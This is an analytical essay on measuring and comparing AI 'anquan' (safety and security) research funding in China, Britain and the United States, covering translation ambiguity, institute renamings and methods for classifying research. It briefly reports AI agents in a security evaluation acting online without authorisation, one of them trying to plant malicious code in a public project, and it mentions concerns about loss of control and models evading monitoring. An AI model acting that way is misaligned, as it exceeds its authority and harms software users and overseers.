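The two NSFC calls are the better test, because both are entirely about AI. Anquan of any kind makes up about 25% of their RMB 38 million, which would pass Zhang's threshold but fail the international one. Accident prevention and alignment alone make up 6.4%, which would fail both. If all the unsettled topics were safety work, the figure would be 14%, which would pass Zhang's threshold. Officials could therefore easily meet a minimum percentage for AI anquan by relabelling, unless the rule also specified what counts.

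### Concordia AI's judgement on state investment

The same Sixth Tone article, from January 2024, reported Concordia AI's judgement that China had not yet made a major state investment in safety research, through either NSFC grants or government plans and pilots. Three of the four programmes in the worked example, together worth RMB 606 million, had already been announced by then. Anyone who counted every programme that mentions anquan would therefore think the judgement was wrong.

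The May 2024 edition of Concordia AI's *The State of AI Safety in China* uses a much narrower definition. It covers only frontier AI, meaning highly capable general models and narrow systems with dangerous capabilities, such as those for bioengineering. It includes misuse and robustness against attack, but excludes the cybersecurity of model weights, data security and military uses. Police databases and opinion monitoring are also outside this definition. Self-driving cars and credit-scoring models most likely are too, since they are specialised systems without that kind of dangerous capability. Of the RMB 606 million, only about RMB 1 million remains, for the two directions in the generative AI call that Concordia AI listed.

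The judgement was therefore sound on its own terms, at least for these programmes. It would also hold for all accident prevention and alignment, frontier or not, since the three programmes had only about RMB 10 million for that work. But it depends on a definition that excludes AI used for policing and opinion monitoring. Including those tasks brings the total for the three programmes to about RMB 172 million, which many people would call major. Concordia AI did not say how much funding it would count as major.

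Concordia AI had already softened its position by May 2024. The new edition said that national science funding had "begun devoting greater attention to AI safety" and noted NSFC's first call for projects on value alignment. The data science call followed in November. All three of its governance topics include work that Concordia AI's definition covers, such as alignment, attacks on agents and watermarking, so the sum under that definition could rise from RMB 1 million to nearly RMB 10 million, which is still only 1.5% of the RMB 641 million.

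Concordia AI published a 2026 edition of its report in July and listed "AI safety funding" among the topics of its 15 October newsletter. The sentence from January 2024 was written before most of the money that fits its own definition was on offer, so the newer edition is a better source for 2026.

Research output has grown much faster than these labelled sums suggest. Concordia AI counted nearly 15 Chinese papers a month on frontier AI safety in the half-year before May 2024. EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026) gives Concordia AI's count as about 36 for June 2025 and 57 for April 2026. University salaries, company budgets and general AI grants probably pay for the researchers' time and computers. Fu Jie, a researcher in Hong Kong who studies how models reach their decisions, told Sixth Tone that safety took up less than 30% of his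 time, partly because he could not get enough funding for it. If a general grant covers such a researcher's salary, some of the money goes to safety research, but the grant's title and call guide will not show how much.

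## Comparing Chinese figures with those of other countries

The RMB 641 million from the keyword count cannot be meaningfully compared with the £8.5 million that the British government announced in May 2024 for research on "systemic AI safety". The British grants come to roughly RMB 78 million at the 2024 exchange rate of about RMB 9.2 to the pound, which is about an eighth of the Chinese figure. But the Chinese figure includes police forensics, border surveillance and repairs to the domain name system, and Britain pays for work of that kind from budgets that nobody calls AI safety.

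### One rule for both countries

A fair comparison applies the same rule about what counts, whether wide or narrow, to every country. If cybersecurity counts for China, it must also count for Britain. Jeffrey Ding told Sixth Tone that work on AI security can be "a building block" for handling the risks of more advanced systems. Someone who agrees has a good reason to count that work, provided they count it everywhere.

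A small test compares Chinese figures with British spending on AI safety research, with and without the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR). LASR is a partnership of state agencies and universities that studies AI and national security, including cyberattack and defence. The British government announced an initial £8.22 million for it in November 2024, and including this money adds security research to the British figure. The Chinese column uses the four programmes already sorted by task.

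| Rule | China (RMB million) | Britain (RMB million) | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different rules: every programme that mentions anquan for China, only the safety grants for Britain | 641 | 78 | China spends 8 times as much |
| Accident prevention and alignment on both sides | 12.3 | Up to 78 | Britain spends up to 6 times as much |
| All work on making AI itself safe or secure, on both sides | 49.8 | Up to 154 | Britain spends up to 3 times as much |

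The British sums are upper limits because they are not sorted by topic here. Ministers described the systemic safety grants as funding research on deepfakes, misinformation and cyberattacks as well as on failures in critical systems, so some of that money belongs under content control or cybersecurity. Part of LASR's work also concerns AI as a tool for attackers and defenders.

Neither column is a national total. The British sums come from two announcements, one of them for a first instalment, and the figures leave out spending on salaries and computers at both Britain's AI institute and CAICT. The comparison shows only that which country appears to spend more depends on whether both are counted by the same rule.

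An even wider rule that also counted ordinary cybersecurity would again include most of China's RMB 228 million cyberspace programme. The British total would then have to include cybersecurity grants from EPSRC, the main British funder of engineering research, and probably some police technology. Until someone adds these up, the British cell should stay empty, because entering RMB 154 million would repeat the original mistake.

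### The British institute's new name

In February 2025, Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, ministers tied the new name to a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. The institute gained a criminal misuse team, run jointly with the Home Office, and a partnership with the defence ministry's science laboratory. It would not focus on bias or freedom of speech.

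Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, said in the same release that the institute's work "won't change", and its chair, Ian Hogarth, said it had focused on security from the start. Other observers disagreed about what had happened. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), in its database of AI policies, describes the mandate as broader than before, covering both safety and security. The AI Now Institute's *AI Now statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* described the defence partnership as a turn towards military and national security uses of AI. The Center for AI Policy's *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025) called the change a potentially dangerous narrowing to harms with "a clear perpetrator", which would leave out malfunctioning systems in a power grid or financial market.

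The institute's later work doesn't fit that last reading very well. Ten days after the renaming, Kyle warned Parliament that risks might come from the models themselves as well as from people who misuse them (Parallel Parliament, *Monday 24th February 2025*, 2025). In July 2025 the institute launched the Alignment Project, a £15 million fund for alignment research, with money from foreign governments and companies as well as its own. A search for British bodies with "safety" in their names would miss this fund.

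A year later the institute was still studying misbehaving models. *英国AI安全机构披露：Anthropic与OpenAI模型在安全测试中失控* (吕, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, summarised the institute's report on 122 test runs that began in July 2026. In ten of them, AI agents acted on the live internet without authorisation, and one tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. The test was a cybersecurity evaluation, but the institute concluded that harm can also come from agents that exceed their authority, which is an alignment problem or close to one.

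When counting funding, the British institute's exclusion of bias matters more than its change of name. Discrimination makes up nine of the 31 risks in China's standard on generative AI services, and one part of an NSFC topic covers unfairness in generated content. An analyst would have to either adopt the institute's remit and exclude this Chinese work, or adopt the Chinese list and search the rest of the British budget for bias research, which is unlikely to have "safety" in its title.

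### The American institute and "Super Intelligence"

The American change went further, because the new name contains neither "safety" nor "security". On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) lists six tasks for CAISI, none of which mentions safety, alignment or loss of control.

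- CAISI writes guidelines for the security of AI systems and helps industry with voluntary standards.
- It tests AI for capabilities that threaten national security, especially in cyberattack, biology and chemical weapons.
- It compares American AI with that of adversaries and assesses the state of international competition.
- It looks for backdoors, other vulnerabilities and foreign influence in adversaries' systems.
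- It coordinates testing with other agencies, including the Defense Department and the intelligence services.
- It opposes "burdensome" foreign regulation and promotes American dominance of AI standards.

By the direction test, the work on weapons is safety work, while the guidelines and the search for backdoors are security work. The tasks on competition and standards would not count as either in most budgets in English-speaking countries, but they concern something similar to the "technological imbalance" that China's state security minister lists among the risks of AI. An analyst who counts that kind of work as anquan in China has to count it for CAISI as well.

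Carvao (2025), in *Renaming US AI Safety Institute about priorities not semantics*, argues that the institute's new name, CAISI, marks a real shift from reducing long-term risk to innovation, speed and competitiveness. CAISI's list of tasks is stronger evidence for this than the British press release is for a similar claim about Britain. But CAISI still tests whether models can help with biological weapons, and Concordia AI counts such testing as AI safety when Chinese researchers do it.

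The two renamings and the founding of China's own association make a count of names misleading. A search for state-backed bodies with "AI safety" in their English names would have found them in Britain and the United States but not China in January 2025, and in China but neither of the others by July.

#### Replacing "AI" itself

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order making "Super Intelligence", or SI, the federal government's term for AI in official documents (Compton, 2026, *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*). The order covers letters, websites, reports and policy documents but does not change statutes. It takes its definition from the existing law on artificial intelligence, so the new term covers the same technology as the old one.

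Agencies have followed the order unevenly. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found a State Department page that opens with "Super Intelligence" and then uses "AI" four times. The Energy Department announced awards to advance "Super Intelligence for science", but six of the 12 projects it listed had "AI" in their names. California's governor ordered state agencies to keep using the term "artificial intelligence".

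These changes make an English keyword count unreliable in several ways. A search for "AI safety" in federal documents will find less after September 2026 even if spending is constant, so an analyst may mistakenly report a cut. Adding "SI" to the search brings in the SI units of measurement, a main concern of NIST, the standards agency that houses CAISI. Adding "superintelligence" causes a similar problem because the word used to mean a hypothetical system more capable than any human. Ted Lieu, a Democratic congressman, said in a post on X reported by Giella that Congress would keep the term for models close to that level. A search will therefore return studies of how to control such a system alongside ordinary software for geologists.

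Dates can mislead too. NIST published *Super intelligence* (2017), its general page on AI, in June 2017 and altered it on 30 September 2026, the day after the order. A program that pairs the current title with the original date would wrongly show that NIST had a superintelligence programme in 2017. The page still links to the AI Risk Management Framework under its old name.

CAISI may have changed its name again. In October 2026 the British AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* referred to a partner called the "Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence", which is apparently the same centre. If so, it has had three names in less than three years.

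### The British change in Chinese

The American name change is visible in Chinese because a literal translation of CAISI's name replaces anquan with the words for standards and innovation. The British institute is 人工智能安全研究所 under both its old and new English names. Zhao opens with the British renaming and adds that the English acronym, AISI, also stayed the same.

The Chinese press still uses that name. It appears in the newspaper report on the 122 test runs, in a Xinhua dispatch of October 2026 carried by 东方财富网, *英国机构呼吁加强前沿AI安全管理* (2026), and in a December report on models that are harder to monitor, 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026). A Chinese researcher who follows the institute only through such reports would have no reason to suspect that its English name had changed. But the unchanged Chinese name also helps with counting, because a Chinese keyword count of foreign institutes gives the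 same result for Britain before and after February 2025, which is closer to what happened to the institute's work than the English count is.

### German, French, Japanese and Korean

French, Japanese and Korean all have ways to distinguish safety from security, although they don't mark the difference in the same places. The Center for AI Policy therefore overstated the case when it wrote, about the British renaming, that English is one of the few languages to make the distinction.

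| Language | Safety | Security | A state body that works on AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | Sicherheit | Sicherheit | Bundesamt für Sicherheit in der Informationstechnik, the information security office |
| French | *sécurité* in aviation, *sûreté* in nuclear power | *sûreté* in aviation, *sécurité* in nuclear power | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) |
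| Japanese | 安全 (*anzen*) or セーフティ (*sēfuti*) | セキュリティ (*sekyuriti*); 安全保障 (*anzen hoshō*) for national security | AIセーフティ・インスティテュート |
| Korean | 안전 (*anjeon*) | 보안 (*boan*); 안보 (*anbo*) for national security | 인공지능안전연구소 |
| Chinese | 安全 (*anquan*) | 安全 (*anquan*) | 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络 |

German is the closest match to Chinese. *Sicherheit* means both safety and security, so *KI-Sicherheit* is as ambiguous as AI anquan. German engineers avoid the ambiguity by using compounds such as *funktionale Sicherheit* (functional safety) and *IT-Sicherheit* (IT security), or by using the English words. A keyword count of German grants for *KI-Sicherheit* would therefore mix work on AI systems that misread scans with work on the theft of models.

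French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but their meanings swap between industries. An airport's *sûreté* staff look for weapons, while *sûreté* at a nuclear plant means preventing accidents. The French AI institute, INESIA, announced in January 2025, has *sécurité* in its name, and its members include the national cybersecurity agency. A translator into English has to choose between "safety" and "security" for INESIA, just as for a Chinese body.

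Japanese and Korean are the most useful comparisons, because their words for safety, *anzen* and *anjeon*, come from the same two characters as *anquan*. In both languages, other words now cover most of the security meanings, so *anzen* and *anjeon* mainly mean protection from harm. When Japan named its institute in February 2024, it used the English loanword for "safety", written phonetically, instead of *anzen*. Korea's institute opened that November with *anjeon* in its name, and Korean readers would not normally take it for a cybersecurity office.

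Chinese and German share the ambiguity between safety and security, as does French to some extent. The range of official work covered by the one word seems particular to China. TC260 includes the removal of political speech under *anquan* because the Party has a broad concept of national security and because AI rules are part of internet regulation. The word itself doesn't require this, and a German ministry could use *Sicherheit* the same way. A German total needs to be divided mainly into safety and security, while a Chinese one also needs content control and the protection of Party rule taken out.

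### Measuring the words around "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure such differences by counting which words appear near "safety" and anquan in official texts from the EU, the United States and China. Their texts date from 2023 to 2025 and include the EU's AI Act, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. A program moved a window of 15 tokens (words or fixed phrases) through each collection, one step at a time, and recorded which terms appeared together. Guo and Zhang scored each pair by normalised pointwise mutual information:

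NPMI(x, y) = log₂[P(x, y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log₂ P(x, y)

P(x) is the share of windows that contain the term x, and P(x, y) is the share that contain both x and y. A score of 0 means the two terms appear together as often as chance would predict, and a score of 1 means they appear only together.

| Texts | Word studied | Three nearest neighbours | Windows containing the nearest one |
|---|---|---|---|
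| EU | safety | health (0.517), security (0.319), trustworthy AI (0.270) | 975 |
| United States | safety | robustness (0.383), reliability (0.342), risk mitigation (0.225, tied with auditor) | 15 |
| China | anquan | stability (0.242), evaluation (0.226), rights and interests (0.225) | 135 |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product to certify, the United States treats it as a system to optimise, and China treats it as infrastructure to keep stable. They argue that the three use the same vocabulary to govern different things, which they call "structural incommensurability", and that technical adjustment alone cannot align them.

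The EU result is the firmest. "Health" occurs 83 times, and the AI Act repeats the phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American result is very weak. "Safety" occurs only 26 times in the US texts, and "robustness" seems to occur once. "Robustness" appears in 15 of the 15-token windows, the number a single occurrence would produce, and 14 of those also contain "safety", as they would if the two words were adjacent. "Reliability" also appears in 15 windows, 12 of them shared with "safety". The evidence that US texts treat safety as an engineering property therefore probably comes from one list in one document.

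The window may also cover different amounts of text in each language. The published scores imply about 2,000 windows for the United States, 7,400 for the EU and 6,200 for China. The terms in the American frequency table occur about 1,930 times in all, so the program seems to have processed little except those key terms, and 15 of them could span several sentences. The terms in the Chinese table account for only about 2,200 of some 6,200 tokens, which suggests that more ordinary words remained and each window covered less text.

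Readers also cannot compare the sizes of the scores across the three collections. Anquan appears in 37% of the Chinese windows, so it cannot score highly with any other word. "Rights and interests" never appears without anquan nearby, yet it scores only 0.225, far below "robustness", which has one mention. The order of neighbours within a collection is informative, but a score of 0.517 for safety and health and 0.242 for anquan and stability doesn't mean that Europeans make the first connection twice as strongly as the Chinese make the second.

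The choice of texts is another difficulty, since the study does not list them all. The most common term in the American collection, with 209 mentions, is "automated system", the standard phrase in the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, which was published in 2022, before the study's period. In the Chinese collection, "labelling" and "identifiers" score highly as central terms, as they would in any collection that included the rules on labelling AI-generated content. Guo and Zhang warn that policy texts may differ from enforcement and that their study is a snapshot of one period. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, so it was out of force for most of the last year they cover.

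#### Whether the three govern different objects

The study also applies different rules to the two languages. Guo and Zhang compare the neighbours of "safety" alone with those of anquan, which covers both "safety" and "security". A like-for-like comparison would first merge the two English words. This would raise the American count from 26 mentions to 51 and the European count from 154 to 247, compared with 196 for anquan. It would surely change some of the neighbours too. For example, "threat" is close to anquan in the Chinese texts, and English writers tend to put it near "security".

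Even if the neighbours stayed the same, they would show a difference in emphasis, which is not enough to show that the objects differ. "Robustness" is also among the twenty nearest neighbours of "safety" in the EU texts, and TC260's risk framework has an entry on it. Chinese, American and British bodies all look for backdoors in models. Grants to detect poisoned training data in Wuhan and Bristol have the same object, whatever the purpose of the surrounding policy, so an analyst can put them in the same row.

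A weaker version of the claim holds up. The same word leads to different administrative procedures in each place, such as certification in the EU and registration with the internet regulator in China, and funding depends on those procedures. Totals of what each government spends under its own heading therefore cannot be compared. Sorting the projects by subject can make the totals comparable where the project descriptions are good enough, so the obstacles are labour and evidence.

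### A third of AI research money

The difference between languages would matter in practice if governments adopted the one-third target from the international appeal of November 2023. Similar proposals use other measures. Zhang Ya-Qin's 10% was a share of capital, while Lee Kai-Fu, a former head of Google China who now runs an AI company, proposed a target of at least a fifth of researchers. A firm could hire enough people to meet Lee's target, give them hardly any computing power, and fall far short of the other two.

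Suppose a government spends 100 million on AI research: 8 million on accident prevention and alignment, 12 million on protecting AI systems, 15 million on content control and 65 million on everything else. These invented figures show how the language of the target affects the result. An English-speaking official who takes "safety" in the narrow sense reports 8%. A German official working from *Sicherheit* could also count the protection of AI systems and report 20%. A Chinese official working from anquan could, without misusing the word, add content control, report 35% and announce that the country had met the target.

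The scientists who signed the appeal probably agreed about what they meant, since they were responding to the risks of advanced AI discussed at international meetings that autumn. But a budget office that received the sentence in Chinese translation would not have to follow their meaning. Britain would have the opposite problem, because an official who applied a "safety" target strictly by name would leave out the AI Security Institute and therefore its Alignment Project.

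Each language would therefore need a list of what counts toward the target, with a separate minimum for accident prevention and alignment. Countries would also have to calculate total AI research spending in the same way. A country that counts police face recognition as AI research would have to spend far more on safety to reach the one-third target than a country that counts it as policing.

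## How analysts have separated the meanings

A budget office listing what counts toward a spending target needs a way to decide which Chinese work to include. Analysts have tried several methods that don't depend on how a translator renders anquan. Unlike Guo and Zhang's study, these methods also don't depend on which words appear near it. None was designed to add up grants, so each needs some adjustment before it can be used to count funding.

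### Reading for a named danger

In his 2024 essay for the Carnegie Endowment, Sheehan examined whether Chinese scientists and officials described catastrophic harm from advanced AI, rather than relying on the word anquan. He wrote "safety/security" where the context did not make the word's meaning clear.

One of his early examples is a 2021 paper by Wen Gao, who runs a major AI laboratory and is a dean at Peking University, and others. The paper described a general AI that improves itself until it far surpasses human thinking, and argued that without countermeasures the "default result will inevitably be catastrophic". The argument was not new, but Gao is the only scientist who has led a Politburo study session on AI.

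Sheehan also traced the request that AI be "always under human control" up the political hierarchy. An expert committee of the Ministry of Science and Technology made it in September 2021, and Xi Jinping's Global AI Governance Initiative repeated it almost word for word in October 2023. Senior leaders had for years asked for AI that was "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", but Sheehan reads this older slogan as a demand for national security and sovereign control over the technology. Both phrases mention control, so a search for that word could not have separated them.

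Sheehan inferred that the clause on AI anquan in the Third Plenum decision of July 2024 meant large-scale threats to the public, because it appears near food, drugs and biosafety. He ruled out "with confidence" that it meant AI-generated content, because another section of the decision deals with that. This now looks too confident, since the head of the internet regulator later explained the decision partly in terms of fabricated information.

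Official commentaries did not settle the matter either. One explainer mentioned employment, privacy and the norms of international relations. An opinion article in the *People's Daily* came much closer to Western concerns by calling for research into "frontier safety technology" for large models. Sheehan called the overall picture mixed.

The method is good at showing that a concern exists and roughly when it reached a given level of government, but poor at showing how much work the concern produces, because it collects passages that mention a danger and doesn't measure everything else. It also misses safety research described in plainer language. NSFC's call for more "harmless" generative models is a call for alignment research, but nothing in that wording suggests catastrophe.

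### The objection about political control

In July 2025 Alex Colville of the China Media Project argued that analysts such as Sheehan had overestimated the agreement. Colville's main example is a pledge on AI anquan that 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Huawei, signed in December 2024. The pledge proposed a system for testing models, and its English version used "AI safety and security". Scott Singer, also of Carnegie, took it as a sign of "surprising consensus" between Chinese and foreign developers on preventing catastrophic risks.

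Colville compared the pledge with the national standard on generative AI services, whose 31 risks begin with violations of "core socialist values". Ten of the 17 companies had contributed to the standards, so Colville inferred that they probably understood the pledge the same way. A set of sample test questions, written partly by a body that helped draft the standard, treats advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power and academic research as a possible form of extremism.

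The China Media Project also asked three Chinese chatbots, in English, to recommend exchange programmes for preserving Uyghur culture. The models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's work instead. Alibaba's Qwen3 named some but also praised the government.

This is good evidence that political censorship is part of what Chinese companies test under the name of AI anquan, but weaker evidence that their pledge meant nothing else. A company can filter answers about Uyghurs because the law requires it and still test whether its model helps people make weapons. The better test is whether companies keep their promises on frontier risks. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that none of the Chinese companies that signed the 2024 international commitments in Seoul had fulfilled them, although compliance elsewhere was patchy too.

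#### Later documents

Sorting the documents by how binding they are resolves much of the disagreement. In *AI Policy in China*, a talk based on Concordia AI's work, Kwan Yee Ng describes Chinese policy as layers that run from binding regulations to voluntary standards. Sheehan's evidence comes mostly from less binding documents, such as speeches, ethical norms and a sentence in a Party decision, while Colville's comes from more binding ones. Issue #21 of Concordia AI's newsletter, AI Safety in China, explains that the standard on generative AI is formally a recommendation, but that companies have to submit their keyword lists and test data when they register a service.

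Sheehan's reading has held up well. He wrote that a new institution like the British and American institutes would be a stronger signal than any statement, and the China AI Safety and Development Association appeared six months later. The Carnegie Endowment traces the association to a small group of scientists who became concerned in the late 2010s, and to well-connected advisers such as Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister. TC260's frameworks and the *Qiushi* essay have since described loss of control plainly. Concordia AI reported in September 2026 that China's AI regulator had also flagged loss of control.

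The binding rules have changed much less. The final 2025 standard left out the deception and self-copying that TC260 had mentioned in 2024. Issue #24 of AI Safety in China reports that a major state-affiliated think tank acknowledged the risk of losing control of a general AI, but gave it medium-to-low priority because it considered the risk unlikely in the near term.

Some Chinese officials may also be less worried because they trust the state to step in. Lily Kuo suggests in *The surprising reasons China is sceptical of AI safety calls* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing could respond to a rogue AI by pulling the plug, blacking out the internet and arresting those responsible. *Is China Having an AI Safety Debate?* (SCSP, 2026) reports that Xi repeated at the September summit in Washington that AI must stay under human control, in the same month that China's foreign ministry dismissed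 American calls for a slowdown as "fearmongering".

A standards working group on AI anquan that first met in March 2026 could be evidence for either side. According to issue #26 of AI Safety in China, its chair, Shanghai AI Laboratory director Zhou Bowen, asked members to anticipate frontier risks. Its vice-chairs come from CAICT, the national computer emergency response centre, a police ministry institute and a centre that evaluates information security. A grant to such a group could pay for work on any of the six meanings of AI anquan, so analysts have to look at what each project does.

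### Narrowing the scope to frontier AI

Concordia AI avoids much of the ambiguity by leaving out most of what AI anquan covers. Its 2024 edition of *The State of AI Safety in China* covers only frontier AI. It excludes the protein-structure predictor AlphaFold as a low-risk specialised system and GPT-3 as a general model below the frontier.

Concordia AI built its research database from papers released between April 2023 and May 2024 to which Chinese authors had contributed substantially. The papers had to study frontier models, which in practice meant large models or AI for scientific research. Concordia AI assigned each paper to alignment, robustness, "systemic safety" or monitoring, and split monitoring into evaluations, interpretability and other work.

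To find the main research groups, Concordia AI looked at each paper's last two or three authors, who usually guide the research. A group qualified if at least one of its researchers held that position on three or more papers. Eleven groups qualified, two fewer than in October 2023, although the monthly number of papers had risen from about 6 to nearly 15. The list became shorter because Concordia AI had made its criteria stricter. It removed five groups, merged two and added four.

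The rules work well for the purpose, but they have side effects that matter when someone uses the results to estimate funding.

- Interpretability research looks scarce, partly because much of it studies models too small to qualify.
- "Systemic safety" includes watermarking and deepfake detection, so some work that could count as content control enters even this narrow set.
- The alignment tests include a benchmark from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, FLAMES, that covers Chinese values such as harmony as well as ordinary harmlessness.
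- The "Chinese" groups include Microsoft Research Asia, which belongs to an American company, and a ByteDance team whose relevant researchers were in the United States. Chinese grants may have paid for little of their work.

Concordia AI also found that several influential industry associations had set up committees or projects on AI anquan, but they focused mainly on content and data security. An analyst who counted them by name would therefore have added a good deal of money for work that Concordia AI had deliberately excluded.

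According to EconoTimes, the 2026 edition lists 28 key groups, 20 of them at universities, and credits the Shanghai AI Laboratory with contributing to about one paper in ten. The rise from 11 groups to 28 is hard to interpret without knowing the threshold for inclusion, because a change in that threshold caused the earlier fall from 13 to 11. The monthly paper counts are a more reliable measure of growth, provided that the definition of a frontier model has been updated, since a model that counted as frontier in 2024 would be unremarkable now.

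### Comparing what institutions do

*Chinese AISI Counterparts*, a study from October 2024, looked for Chinese bodies that did the same work as the British and American AI safety institutes. It took three core functions from earlier research on the institutes: technical research, including safety evaluations; standards; and cooperation at home and abroad.

The researchers reviewed English-language reporting and searched in Chinese on Google, on the Chinese search engine Sogou and within Chinese government sites, combining 人工智能安全 with words for testing, standards, international cooperation and diplomacy. To qualify, an institution had to be part of the government or close to it and perform at least one of the functions. If that function was a minor part of its work, the researchers required more than one sign of engagement, such as several publications.

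The study identified five bodies as the most promising partners. CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) perform all three functions. TC260 was included for its work on standards, and a Tsinghua University institute on international AI governance for its work on cooperation. The study expressed more caution about the Cyberspace Administration, which can keep an unsafe model off the market but is also the main censorship office, and about the Peng Cheng Laboratory, which has close military links. It also expressed doubt about the importance of a "Chinese AI Safety Network" whose website was only in English.

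This method gained some support four months later, when China's own association appeared with CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Tsinghua among its founders. Xue Lan, who leads the Tsinghua institute, and Fu Ying, its honorary chair, were among the people behind the association. Searching for "AI Safety Institute" in Chinese or using a list of English names would have led to those bodies less directly.

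Bodies that perform the same function can have different aims, however. BAAI, which receives money from the city of Beijing and the Ministry of Science and Technology, runs a testing platform called FlagEval with a category for "safety and values". Some items test whether a model produces material that helps with cyberattacks or crime, or reveals private information. Others test whether it harms "the national image" or "maliciously slanders the CCP". A British evaluator would recognise the procedure for all of these items, but the purpose of only some. The study notes this difference and describes what each body tests as well as its function.

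The method has a bigger gap when used to count funding, because the study deliberately excludes organisations, such as NSFC, that fund AI safety work without doing any. It can help an analyst decide which grant recipients are likely to do safety research, but it does not identify the grants.

### Classifying research papers

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project linked to CSET, sorts papers by subject on a far larger scale. It defines AI safety research as work to make AI systems perform their intended functions in real-world conditions with "minimal adverse side effects". This includes work on robustness, defence against malicious inputs, explainability, unwanted bias and alignment. It excludes research that uses AI against crime or network intrusion, because those safety problems exist independently of AI. The definition therefore leaves out most AI for anquan.

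The same definition doesn't settle whether research on content control counts as AI safety. If the law requires a Chinese chatbot to refuse political questions, refusing is arguably one of its intended functions, and research on making it refuse more reliably would count. But where the makers' intent is unstated, ETO assumes that a system isn't meant to do things "a reasonable third party would condemn", and readers in Beijing and Washington could disagree about what those things are.

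To apply the definition, ETO's staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each as AI safety or not. They used these and 15,000 unmarked articles to develop a program that classifies the rest. According to ETO's *Documentation* for its collection of articles, 73.1% of the articles that the program labelled as AI safety in a test were labelled correctly, and the program found 79.8% of the real AI safety articles. For every 100 real AI safety articles, it would find about 80 and wrongly add about 29. The total of 109 is close to the real 100, but the errors may not balance in the same way for each country.

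Other researchers have used much looser rules. The first stage in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) labels a paper "AI safety & reliability" if its title or abstract contains any of 23 words or phrases, including "security", "control", "evaluation" and "testing". The word "evaluation" alone could match many papers, since nearly all papers on language models include some evaluation. *Whose Safety?* (2026) defines safety more narrowly than another classification of papers from overlapping venues, which counts robustness and explainability as safety. It concludes that the scope of safety is "a definitional choice".

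#### China's share

ETO's *AI safety* page counts 11,829 articles from the United States, 6,772 from China, 2,588 from Germany and 2,471 from Britain between 2019 and 2024. Chinese output grew by 365% over the period and American output by 66%. The United States accounts for 30% of the most-cited tenth of articles and China for 16%. An article with authors in both countries counts once for each.

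ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket* give the results of two earlier editions. Each country's article count in the first two rows is calculated from the shares, and the total in the last row from the country figures.

| Period | All AI safety articles | American share | Chinese share | American articles | Chinese articles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | About 30,000 | 40% | 12% | About 12,000 | About 3,600 |
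| 2018–2023 | About 45,000 | 30% | 12% | About 13,500 | About 5,400 |
| 2019–2024 | About 56,000 | 21% | 12% | 11,829 | 6,772 |

The figures don't show that the American share has halved. Moving the period forward by a year drops 2018 and adds 2024. American output was growing, so the American count should have risen. Instead it fell by about 1,700, so the method must also have changed. ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac* mentions more accurate data on authors' institutions, which is the most likely explanation.

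China's steady 12% has a different problem. ETO counts only articles with an English title or abstract, so it misses research published only in Chinese, and it says that Chinese policies have made Chinese-language publications hard to obtain. ETO's *Documentation* for the Research Almanac warns against drawing definitive conclusions about China's total output from these figures. The number of Chinese articles is certainly too low, and the share probably is too. Papers on policing or content control may also be more likely to appear only in Chinese, since their readers are Chinese agencies. In that case the English-language papers would make Chinese research look closer to Western AI safety than it is.

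### A coding guide for funded topics

An analyst can turn the useful parts of these methods into four questions about each funded topic. The answers should come from the Chinese text of the topic's description and targets.

| Question | Possible answers | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| What role does AI play? | Source of the harm, target of the harm, tool, or none | Separates work on AI itself from AI for anquan, as ETO does |
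| Is there an adversary? | An outside attacker, a malicious user, or nobody | Separates attacks and misuse from failures |
| Who or what does the work protect? | Users and bystanders, the model and its owner, networks and data, or the state | Brings out the political purposes that Colville looked for |
| What result does the funder measure? | Errors, conduct that fits intended values, attacks stopped, or forbidden output removed | Shows what researchers must deliver, whatever the heading |

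The answers lead to a class as follows.

- If AI is only a tool, the topic is AI for anquan, whatever the other answers are.
- If AI is the target of an attacker, the topic is protection of AI systems.
- If AI is the source of harm to people and nobody intends the harm, the topic is accident prevention when the funder measures errors, and alignment when it measures whether the model follows intended aims and values.
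- If AI is the source and a malicious user causes the harm, the topic is misuse prevention. This is safety by the direction test, but it needs its own row because it is none of the six meanings.
- If AI is the source and the work protects the state or its approved values, the topic is content control.
- If AI has no part in the work, the topic is cybersecurity, national security or something else, and stays out of the AI total.
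- If the description doesn't answer the questions, or supports two classes about equally well, the class is "cannot tell".

When the answers conflict, the analyst should go by the measured result, since a team has to meet its targets but can largely ignore an introduction. If a topic has separate parts, the analyst should code each part and divide the money among them.

#### Four topics coded

Two of the topics below come from the NSFC calls and two from the National Key R&D Program. The sums are the equal-share estimates used earlier for those programmes.

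| Topic | Role of AI | Adversary | What the work protects | Result measured | Class | RMB million |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value and anquan alignment of large models | Source | Only as pressure that the alignment must withstand | People affected by the model | Harmlessness and usefulness | Alignment | 0.5 |
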